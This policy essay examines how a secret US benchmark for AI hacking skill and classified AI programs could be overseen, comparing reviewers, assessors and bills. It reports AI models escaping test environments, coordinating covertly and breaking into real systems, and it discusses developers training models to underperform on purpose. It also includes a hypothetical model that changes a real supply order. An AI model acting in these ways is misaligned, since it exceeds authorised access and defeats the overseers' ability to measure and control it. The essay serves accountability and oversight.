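Merve Hickok, a critic of the order, gives the main reason for a classified benchmark in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). A public benchmark could let adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Hostile developers could also use its tasks as training material for hacking.

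Developers who knew the test tasks might also train their models to score low on them, because a high score brings a government review and possibly a delay. They could teach a model to fail or refuse those tasks while keeping its skill at similar ones, so it would stay below the threshold without being any safer.

These are strong reasons to keep the tasks secret. Like a cipher key, the tasks are easy to replace if they leak. The reasons are weaker for keeping the method secret, including the number of tasks, the time allowed for each, and the tools a model may use. An attacker would gain little from knowing that a test has 200 tasks. The threshold is a harder case, because a developer that knew it could try to stay just below it. But companies that submit several models will learn roughly where it is anyway.

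The arguments hardly apply to the rules on who may take part, how long each stage lasts and how a developer can dispute a decision. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works." Defenders also said the framework was still evolving, but agencies often publish rules they expect to revise, and companies were already using the framework to plan releases.

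### Errors in a secret standard

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling", as Forlini reported, and objected to regulating such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that rules restrain companies only if people outside them know the rules (Rocco, *Closed-door AI framework leaves public in the dark*). Both objections concern accountability. Secrecy also creates a technical problem, because outsiders cannot correct mistakes in a test they know nothing about.

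Some of the likely mistakes are statistical. Suppose a model could solve 48 percent of all tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark used 100 of them, chosen at random, with a threshold of 50 percent. The model would still reach the threshold about 38 percent of the time by luck. With 1,000 tasks, the chance would fall to about 11 percent. An outsider would need only the number of tasks and the score to judge how much a narrow pass meant.

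A test may also include tasks that are impossible as written or have unintended shortcuts. Testers who give a model too little time or poor tools will underestimate what a determined attacker could do with it. The NSA surely employs people who could notice these mistakes, but it also employed people who understood the alert list, and none of them corrected what the agency was telling the court.

Outsiders could partly check the benchmark without seeing it. They can test the hacking skill of released models themselves, and if a model the NSA had not designated was better at hacking than one it had, something would probably be wrong with the benchmark. They would need to know which models were designated, but in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed that among the things the public did not know. The government could publish the list without revealing any of the benchmark's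 tasks. The list would show attackers which models were worth misusing, but they can usually learn that from developers' announcements already.

Hickok objected that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the GAO, whose auditors had examined NORAD's computers and Patriot's software. She also wrote that nobody would be able to get the criteria or results under FOIA. The order does not suspend FOIA, but the reply of October 30 has so far proved her mostly right about the outcome. She compared AI tests with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria. The comparison is a better argument for publishing results than for publishing the tests themselves. Designing a car to pass a public crash test usually makes it safer, but a model does not become safer by learning to fail a public hacking test.

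A secret benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. In July, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the failure on August 26. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

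Protect Democracy cites the incident to show what quick disclosure can achieve, and complains that evaluators cannot know whether the government's framework tests for such behavior. Judging by the public text of the order, the benchmark would not, because it measures whether a model can break into a computer rather than whether it will do so without being asked. The review also comes shortly before release, whereas the models in the incident were still in internal testing. A developer can consult the government earlier, but the order does not require it to. The incident is weaker evidence against classification, because OpenAI controlled the transcripts and chose to let the investigators publish.

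### What Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release, and it has continued to publish some of its findings. When it described its approach in 2024, it said it would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would release only selected results. It has also made its testing software, Inspect, freely available, so other researchers can examine the software even though they don't have the secret test tasks.

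Outsiders can learn a lot from even a partial release. In December 2024, for example, the institute and CAISI's predecessor published a joint report on OpenAI's model o1. The American testers had tried the model on 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45 percent of them, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models they tested. Because the report gave the number of challenges, readers could work out that o1 led by only four and treat the result as modest evidence of greater skill. They could also take into account that developers might have trained their models on the challenges, since these were public.

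The July assessment of Kimi K3 followed a similar pattern. The two institutes publicly reported that the model's safeguards had failed to prevent attempts at cyberattacks, which is useful to a company deciding whether to install it. Criminals can also learn from the finding that the model may help them, but they could have learned this in an afternoon by trying it.

The British example shows that a government can hide the tasks and still report on the models. Publishing the NSA's results could still do harm, because the NSA may be testing for flaws that only it knows about, in which case even a score could be revealing. Conner also asked whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose its early access, and the public would lose one of its few official sources on new models.

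### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI had trouble keeping a director. In April, the government removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July. The head of the unit's parent institute became acting director, and the unit was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, before Trump signed the order, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the unit. On November 8, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),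 published by ABC News, that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who did not want to be named. CAISSI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the unit's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. The unit's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and more money could pay for a larger staff to run better tests.

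CAISSI was always part of the government, so its independence was limited. But it was a technical unit with no power over releases, and it had less reason than the White House to want a particular result. The NSA director already consults Cairncross on which models are covered. Companies send his office the customer lists from which it chooses trusted partners, and the office also answered the FOIA request for the rules. If he also directs the testers, an error or a political favor at one stage is less likely to be challenged at the next.

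Nobody has identified a finding that the White House altered. The evidence for the new arrangement comes mostly from unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. An altered finding would be hard to detect while the unit is not publishing, unless the model's developer complained or an insider leaked the original.

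## Ways to review a classified AI program

The models that the Pentagon and the NSA tested in 2026 came from private companies that also sell to the public. If a government built its own frontier model in secret, outsiders would have no public version to test.

### Proposals for a state project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the top recommendation was for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as capable as people at every kind of thinking. The Washington Times (2024) described the program as modeled on the secret wartime effort to build the first nuclear bomb. The details were less like that effort. The forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*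 (2024) quotes a clause about multiyear contracts, which the government would have signed with AI companies. The commission did not specify in the recommendation how much of the work to classify.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take over the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He wanted much tighter secrecy before then, mainly to stop Chinese spies. This argument is serious because a spy who copies a finished model needs only enough computers to run it, with no need for a scarce material like the plutonium required to build a bomb from a stolen design.

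Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, a research organization, replied in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project might be easier to guard but would concentrate too much power, because nobody outside it would have comparable AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival countries might sabotage such a project rather than wait for it to succeed. Critics also found little evidence in the commission's report that China was in this race.

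A single secret project would also have fewer critics. Today, rival companies, customers and academics test AI companies' models, and some are eager to find faults. The project would have to replace them with people who have security clearances. Governments have tried several ways of doing this for other secret programs, and AI companies began trying another in 2026.

| Reviewer | Access | What the reviewer can publish | Who can end the review |
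|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared expert panel | Whatever the sponsor provides | What the sponsor releases | The sponsor |
| Rival laboratory | Designs, software and test data | Very little | The agency that funds both laboratories |
| Inspector general | Agency records, unless the agency head blocks an audit | Redacted reports | The president |
| Congressional committee | What it can obtain by subpoena or by threatening a budget | Reports, usually after the executive branch reviews them | Its own chamber |
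| Court with technical advisers | What the government files | Redacted opinions | The judge, for the advisers |
| US privacy oversight board | Records on counterterrorism | Unclassified reports | The president, under a disputed power |
| British Technology Advisory Panel | Documents and information it requests | Mostly advice in an official's annual report | The official it advises |
| Dutch review committee | The intelligence agencies' own systems | Public reports with secret annexes | The government, on limited legal grounds |
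| Assessors inside an AI company | Much of what employees can see | Their own reports, with some redactions | Presumably the company |

### Cleared scientists

JASON is a group of a few dozen academic scientists, many of them physicists, who have advised defense and intelligence agencies since 1960. They have security clearances, choose new members themselves and do most of their work in summer. The agency that requests a study pays for it and controls its release.

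In 2006 JASON examined how long the plutonium cores of American nuclear warheads would last. Earlier official estimates of about 45 to 60 years suggested that the country would soon need a large factory to make new ones. After reviewing the weapons laboratories' classified research, JASON concluded that most types would last at least a century, and the government published this conclusion. Few outsiders could check the data, but the conclusion was unwelcome to people who wanted the factory, which is some evidence that JASON was independent.

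JASON has also studied AI, and warned in an unclassified January 2017 report that deep neural networks were hard to validate by the usual methods of software engineering. But companies replace language models every few months, so they are less suited to a summer study than plutonium, which ages slowly. JASON might do more good by examining the design of a classified benchmark, which should outlast any one model.

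The Pentagon has twice tried to drop JASON. In 2002 its research agency, DARPA, ended JASON's contract after the group refused to admit members DARPA had picked, and another Pentagon office took over as sponsor. In 2019 the Pentagon let a later contract lapse, and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories became the new sponsor. JASON survived because it had other potential sponsors, which a panel created for one AI program would lack.

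A panel can avoid this problem by working for somebody outside the program. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to study nuclear weapons safety. They reported publicly that new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown some warheads to be at greater risk of accidental detonation than experts had believed. The laboratories had already found the danger through these calculations, but the panel gave Congress an account from outside the weapons program. Its advice was not binding, and the Navy kept the more easily detonated type of explosive in its Trident warheads.

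A review's scope matters as much as its sponsor. The five experts who reviewed the Clipper chip were right about its cipher, but their report did not cover the part of the chip that failed.

### Rival laboratories

The United States has two laboratories that design nuclear warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore, and each checks the other's work. The country has not exploded a warhead since 1992, so both laboratories rely heavily on computer simulations. Under federal law, each laboratory director must assess the warheads every year and use a "red team" that includes experts from the other laboratories to challenge the assessment.

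Peer review between rival nuclear weapons laboratories is probably the closest existing model for reviewing a secret AI project. The reviewers understand the subject, have the necessary clearances and are motivated to find each other's mistakes. In 2015 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that peer review among the laboratories was working well, but worried that they no longer competed to design complete weapons. Engineers who have not built a new weapon for decades may become worse at reviewing new designs.

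The rivalry has limits because one agency funds both laboratories and their simulations rely on many of the same old test results. An error in those results could mislead both. The public also sees almost none of their arguments. Two teams testing a classified AI model would have a similar problem if they used the same benchmark. Each team would need to write its own tasks, and ideally each would get credit for finding faults the other had missed.

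A single national project would make outside review harder, since it would employ most of the people able to challenge it. The Pentagon currently uses several suppliers, so engineers from one company could test another's model by attacking it on a classified network. They would have commercial reasons to exaggerate what they found, though, and the other company would worry about trade secrets.

### Inspectors general, committees and courts

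Inspectors general can already review classified AI programs. In 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general published an evaluation of how officials managed the contracts for Project Maven, the drone video program. But contract management is easier to audit than the accuracy of a neural network, and to test a model, an office needs its own engineers and computers.

Inspectors general are less independent than they were. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The defense secretary can also block an audit that touches intelligence or war plans, but Congress must then receive the reasons.

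Congressional committees are harder to dismiss, and their control of the budget gives them more leverage. But they have less technical help than they did before 1995, when Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had studied missile defense software carefully. The Government Accountability Office has since rebuilt some of that capacity, but it usually works at a committee's request, so someone on the committee must first know what to ask.

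A legislative committee that knows about a secret program can investigate it thoroughly. Staff of the Senate intelligence committee spent years reviewing more than six million pages of CIA records about the agency's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. They found that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the White House, Congress and the public. CIA employees improperly searched the computer network that the staff were using. In December 2014, after eight months of argument over redactions, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, but the full report is still classified. The staff succeeded because they read the CIA's own messages instead of relying on briefings. In an AI program, the equivalent records would be the test logs.

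Courts are less useful for reviewing most AI. Since 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to appoint outside advisers, including technical ones, with access to classified material. Such an adviser might have helped the judges whom the NSA misinformed about its alert list. But a judge has to suspect that a technical question matters before asking for help. The court also reviews only surveillance, and no judge routinely reviews models used to plan operations or write intelligence summaries.

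### The privacy board and two European inspectors

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board produced the best public reviews of the phone-records programs. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten. Because another seat was already vacant, this left the board with one member and unable to formally start new reviews. Two of the removed members sued. Reggie Walton, the judge who had handled the alert list, ruled for them in May, but an appeals court suspended his ruling in July.

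Even with every seat filled, the board could not review a whole AI program. Its legal mission covers counterterrorism, so it could examine a tool like SKYNET but probably not one that identifies tanks or plans cyber operations against China.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, has a Technology Advisory Panel of scientists and engineers. The panel advises the commissioner on how technology is changing and how agencies could intrude less on privacy, and agencies must give it the information it needs. The prime minister can cut sensitive passages from the commissioner's annual report but in most cases can't remove the commissioner without a vote of both houses of Parliament.

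The British inspectors still missed a large failure. In February 2019 the security service, MI5, told the commissioner that it had kept intercepted data in a computer system without proper controls on copying and deletion. A tribunal later found serious failings going back to late 2014. Inspectors had visited MI5 regularly during those years and had the right to look, but they did not know that this part of the system needed attention. People at MI5 who did know were slow to tell them.

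The Dutch intelligence review committee, known as the CTIVD, has technical specialists with direct access to the computer systems of both Dutch intelligence agencies, so they do not have to wait for managers to choose the documents. In June 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the committee ordered the agencies to delete five bulk datasets that they had kept too long. The datasets held information on millions of people, most of whom were of no interest to the agencies.

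In this case an outside group supplied the complaint, inspectors inside the system checked the facts, and the agencies had to obey. Inspectors like these could have compared the NSA's alert list with its approved numbers in an afternoon. A language model would be harder to inspect, because its records do not show what it would do in an untested situation. To find out, inspectors would need both permission to run experiments on the model and computers on the classified network to run them on.

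### Whistleblowers and expiry dates

An employee of an American intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2018, Congress extended some protection against retaliation to contractors' employees, who can include engineers at AI companies.

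In 2019 this procedure almost failed. An intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine, and the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and credible. Justice Department lawyers said it did not meet the legal definition, so the acting director of national intelligence kept it from Congress. The committees learned that the complaint existed only because Atkinson wrote to them. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

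The definition would also be an obstacle for AI engineers. It covers serious abuses, violations of law and false statements to Congress, among other things. An engineer who thinks a model is less reliable than its managers believe may have no violation to report, and may not be sure of being right. A useful channel would accept technical doubts and send them to someone who could test them.

With fixed declassification dates, records can come out without anyone needing the courage to disclose them. Under the current rules, most historically valuable records are declassified automatically after 25 years, with exceptions for some subjects, including cryptology. Unless an official released it sooner, a report on an AI model's failure in 2026 would therefore stay classified until at least the end of 2051, when it would interest few people besides historians.

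The same rules already allow an official to tie declassification to an event. A program could classify a failure report until the model leaves service, which for a commercial model is often after a year or two. Releasing the report then may expose a weakness that a newer model shares. The official could postpone the release but would have to explain why the weakness was still there.

### Assessors inside the companies

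In 2025, outside testers relied mostly on what companies gave them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described these assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to the company's claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Companies could also restrict what testers published. The research group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual restrictions. METR disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the results.

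Readers of a redacted report cannot judge what has been cut, but METR found a partial answer to this problem. For its review of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and commented on Anthropic's redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the nonpublic evidence the reviewers used, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers also tried to mark each place where this evidence influenced their conclusions.

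METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had given METR access to their most capable internal models. The report stated at the top that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing "that was important to our conclusions". Readers still have to take METR's word for this, but they know exactly what claim they are accepting. The Senate committee that cleared the NSA of tampering with DES offered no statement this specific. Reviewers with security clearances could attach a similar statement to every unclassified summary of a government program without revealing secrets.

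Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors into their companies in the fall of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The groups publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

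Comparing these assessors to bank examiners overstates their independence. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas the companies invited these assessors and could presumably stop inviting them. The arrangement is also too new to have much of a record, and it has not yet been tested by a finding that a company badly wants to keep private.

A METR employee working in Anthropic's office could not review classified use either, because Anthropic itself cannot observe how the Pentagon uses its models. The assessors could examine a government version of a model before delivery, if their agreement covered it and they had any clearances the work required. After delivery, they would depend on the customer, as the company does. They could not do *Frontier* work on a government's own secret model unless the government invited them.

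*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, calls for independent examiners inside AI companies. It cites a precedent closer to the Pentagon, the Defense Contract Management Agency, which already stations staff in weapons manufacturers' plants to watch the work as it happens. The proposal's hazard levels, which defense and intelligence agencies would help write, would cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, a broader range than the NSA's benchmark covers. But the plant inspectors check contractors on the Pentagon's behalf, so the precedent does not show how to review the Pentagon's own work.

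The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director both sets the secret test for covered models and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centers work for the government under long-term agreements, have secure buildings and engineers with security clearances, and don't depend on AI developers for money.

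The proposed assessors depend on the government. One of them, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, does much of its work for the NSA. It would understand the benchmark very well but would be criticizing its main customer. Cleared agencies would also keep the final decision. The proposal would catch more honest mistakes than the present system does, but it would work better if the assessors also sent their findings to a congressional committee.

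### The December deadline and three bills

On December 3, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. All six had signed a September accord with the White House. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will also announce by then how they will introduce controls to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". They promised minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

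Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments do not specify what the auditors may see or publish, and a company could meet this month's deadline by signing a contract with an accounting firm.

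They do not mention classified systems either. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also have agreements to put AI on classified networks, but they are not among the six signers. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, runs the Pentagon's side of those agreements. He could ask for the auditors to cover them, but that would invite criticism of his own program.

Congress has been considering a firmer approach. In July, lawmakers from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits and incident reports for the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to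 add rules to the bill on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

By early December there were three serious bills. According to the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and power to block dangerous models.

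- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The Commerce secretary could stop a release.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require approval before release and rely on independent organizations for the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organizations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

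Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, partly because it would let the regulator limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Its main weakness is that, although the emergency powers would start almost at once, most of the other rules would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, those rules would apply from the second half of 2028.

For classified systems, the most useful difference is whether testing happens inside or outside government. SAFE's evaluators would be government employees, who can get clearances and could examine a model that a company had built for the Pentagon. They might learn about the model before delivery, since the bill covers internal use. Independent organizations would need clearances for their staff, and the Pentagon could refuse to share its modified versions with them. A separate discussion draft, summarized by the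 Office of Rep. Trahan, would have had Commerce's testing unit license such organizations. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for the unit, ten times its present budget, which would pay for substantial secure office space if Congress provided the money.

The bills may not cover what happens after delivery. They regulate developers, and an agency that adapts a model on its own network may not count as one. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office promises incident reporting and penalties for frontier labs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but the announcement does not mention military or intelligence agencies. Other AI laws have exempted national security, so sponsors who want to include it should write that into the bill. Ashley Deeks's proposed law on high-risk national security AI would better fit how agencies use the models,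 and it could work alongside such a bill.

### Would a secret program report its own accident?

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their own models.

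Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an unflattering judgment of its product, though it also had strong reasons to do so. The models had entered other people's systems, and the owners could have found the evidence and gone to the press. OpenAI's incident in July had made people look for similar ones. If Anthropic had hidden a break-in and later been found out, it would have lost customers and perhaps faced regulators.

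Hardly any of these reasons would apply to a classified program. If a model crossed from a practice network into a real one, the same department might own both networks. If it broke into a foreign system, the victim might never learn who was responsible. The testers could go to prison for telling a reporter. An official could sincerely believe that the report revealed a vulnerability and should stay secret.

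Nuclear weapons offer a discouraging precedent. In 1981 the Pentagon published short accounts of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In one, a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The public already knew that the bombs had fallen, but the list gave little idea of how close the accident had come to disaster. The most important fact for safety became public in 2013, when the government released a 1969 memo in which a weapons safety engineer concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

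Officials in secret programs do report some failures when rules require it. The surveillance court's rules require the government to disclose violations, and Justice Department lawyers did so within days of learning how the NSA's alert list worked. But this requirement had no effect during the years when nobody at the NSA recognized a violation.

A similar reporting rule for AI would therefore need a definition that even a tired tester could apply. Testers would argue about what counts as "a serious safety incident", but they could usually agree on whether "the model used a system that its instructions did not authorize". The report should go to someone outside the program, and it should be required even if nothing was damaged, since several of the best lessons come from tests in which nobody got hurt. Inspectors could then compare a sample of test logs with the reports they had received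 to check whether the program was omitting incidents.

### One failure under three arrangements

Suppose a Pentagon team tests a language model on a classified practice network and tells it that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. Somebody has left the network connected to a working supply database. The model gets into the database, notes in its reasoning that the shipping orders look real, and changes one anyway. Two testers discover the change the next morning and correct the order before any truck moves. Nothing has left the classified network.

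Under the first arrangement, the program reviews itself. The testers tell their manager and the database's owner because they need help with the repair. The manager correctly records a wiring error. The model's developer cannot observe the network and learns of the incident only if the manager chooses to tell them. An inspector general or a committee learns of it only if a tester complains, and the testers may see little reason to once the manager has fixed the wiring.

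Under the second arrangement, cleared assessors work beside the team, on terms like those METR has at Anthropic. They read the model's reasoning as well as the network records, so they are more likely to notice that the wiring was only part of the problem. Their agreement lets them brief the developer's cleared staff and send an uncut report to the inspector general. They can also publish a short account with a statement about what the Pentagon removed. But the Pentagon could end the agreement, and assessors who expect to need access again next year may soften their language.

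Under the third approach, a law requires a report whenever a model uses a system it was not authorized to use, and inspectors have direct access to the logs, as in the Netherlands. The testers must file the report within three days. The inspectors then notify the congressional committees, the developer and every other agency that runs the model. They publish the number of incidents each year and release the details when the model leaves service.

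| Who learns | Program reviews itself | Embedded assessors | Duty to report and direct inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Next day | Next day | Next day |
| Model's developer | If the manager calls | Within days | Within days |
| Other agencies using the model | If the manager or developer tells them | Probably, through the developer | Within days |
| Inspector general or outside inspectors | If a tester complains | Within weeks | Within three days |
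| Congressional committees | Probably never | If the inspector general tells them | Within days |
| Public | Probably never | A redacted account within months | A yearly count, then details when the model retires |

These times are invented, but the columns differ mostly because of how many people have to decide to pass the news on. If a report must go through four managers, and each has an 80 percent chance of forwarding it, it reaches the committee 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This can happen even if every manager is honest, as long as each thinks one time in five that the matter is closed.

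The third arrangement is also the most expensive and the most exposed to leaks. More people would know about a weakness in a military model, and one of them might be a spy. It could also overwhelm inspectors with trivial reports, much as NORAD's officers held thousands of routine conferences a year. A program could limit both problems by sending the basic facts to everyone listed in the table and the technical details only to the inspectors and the developer.

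The developer is the easiest of these people to forget but probably the most important to tell, because if the model has a commercial version, the same recklessness may be in a product that millions of people use. The company could test the public model on an imitation of the practice network that contains no secrets. If the model behaved the same way, the company could publish the result without mentioning the Pentagon, and other researchers could repeat the experiment. The test would not reveal a flaw that came from the military version's special training. If a government had built the model for itself, outsiders would have no version to test.
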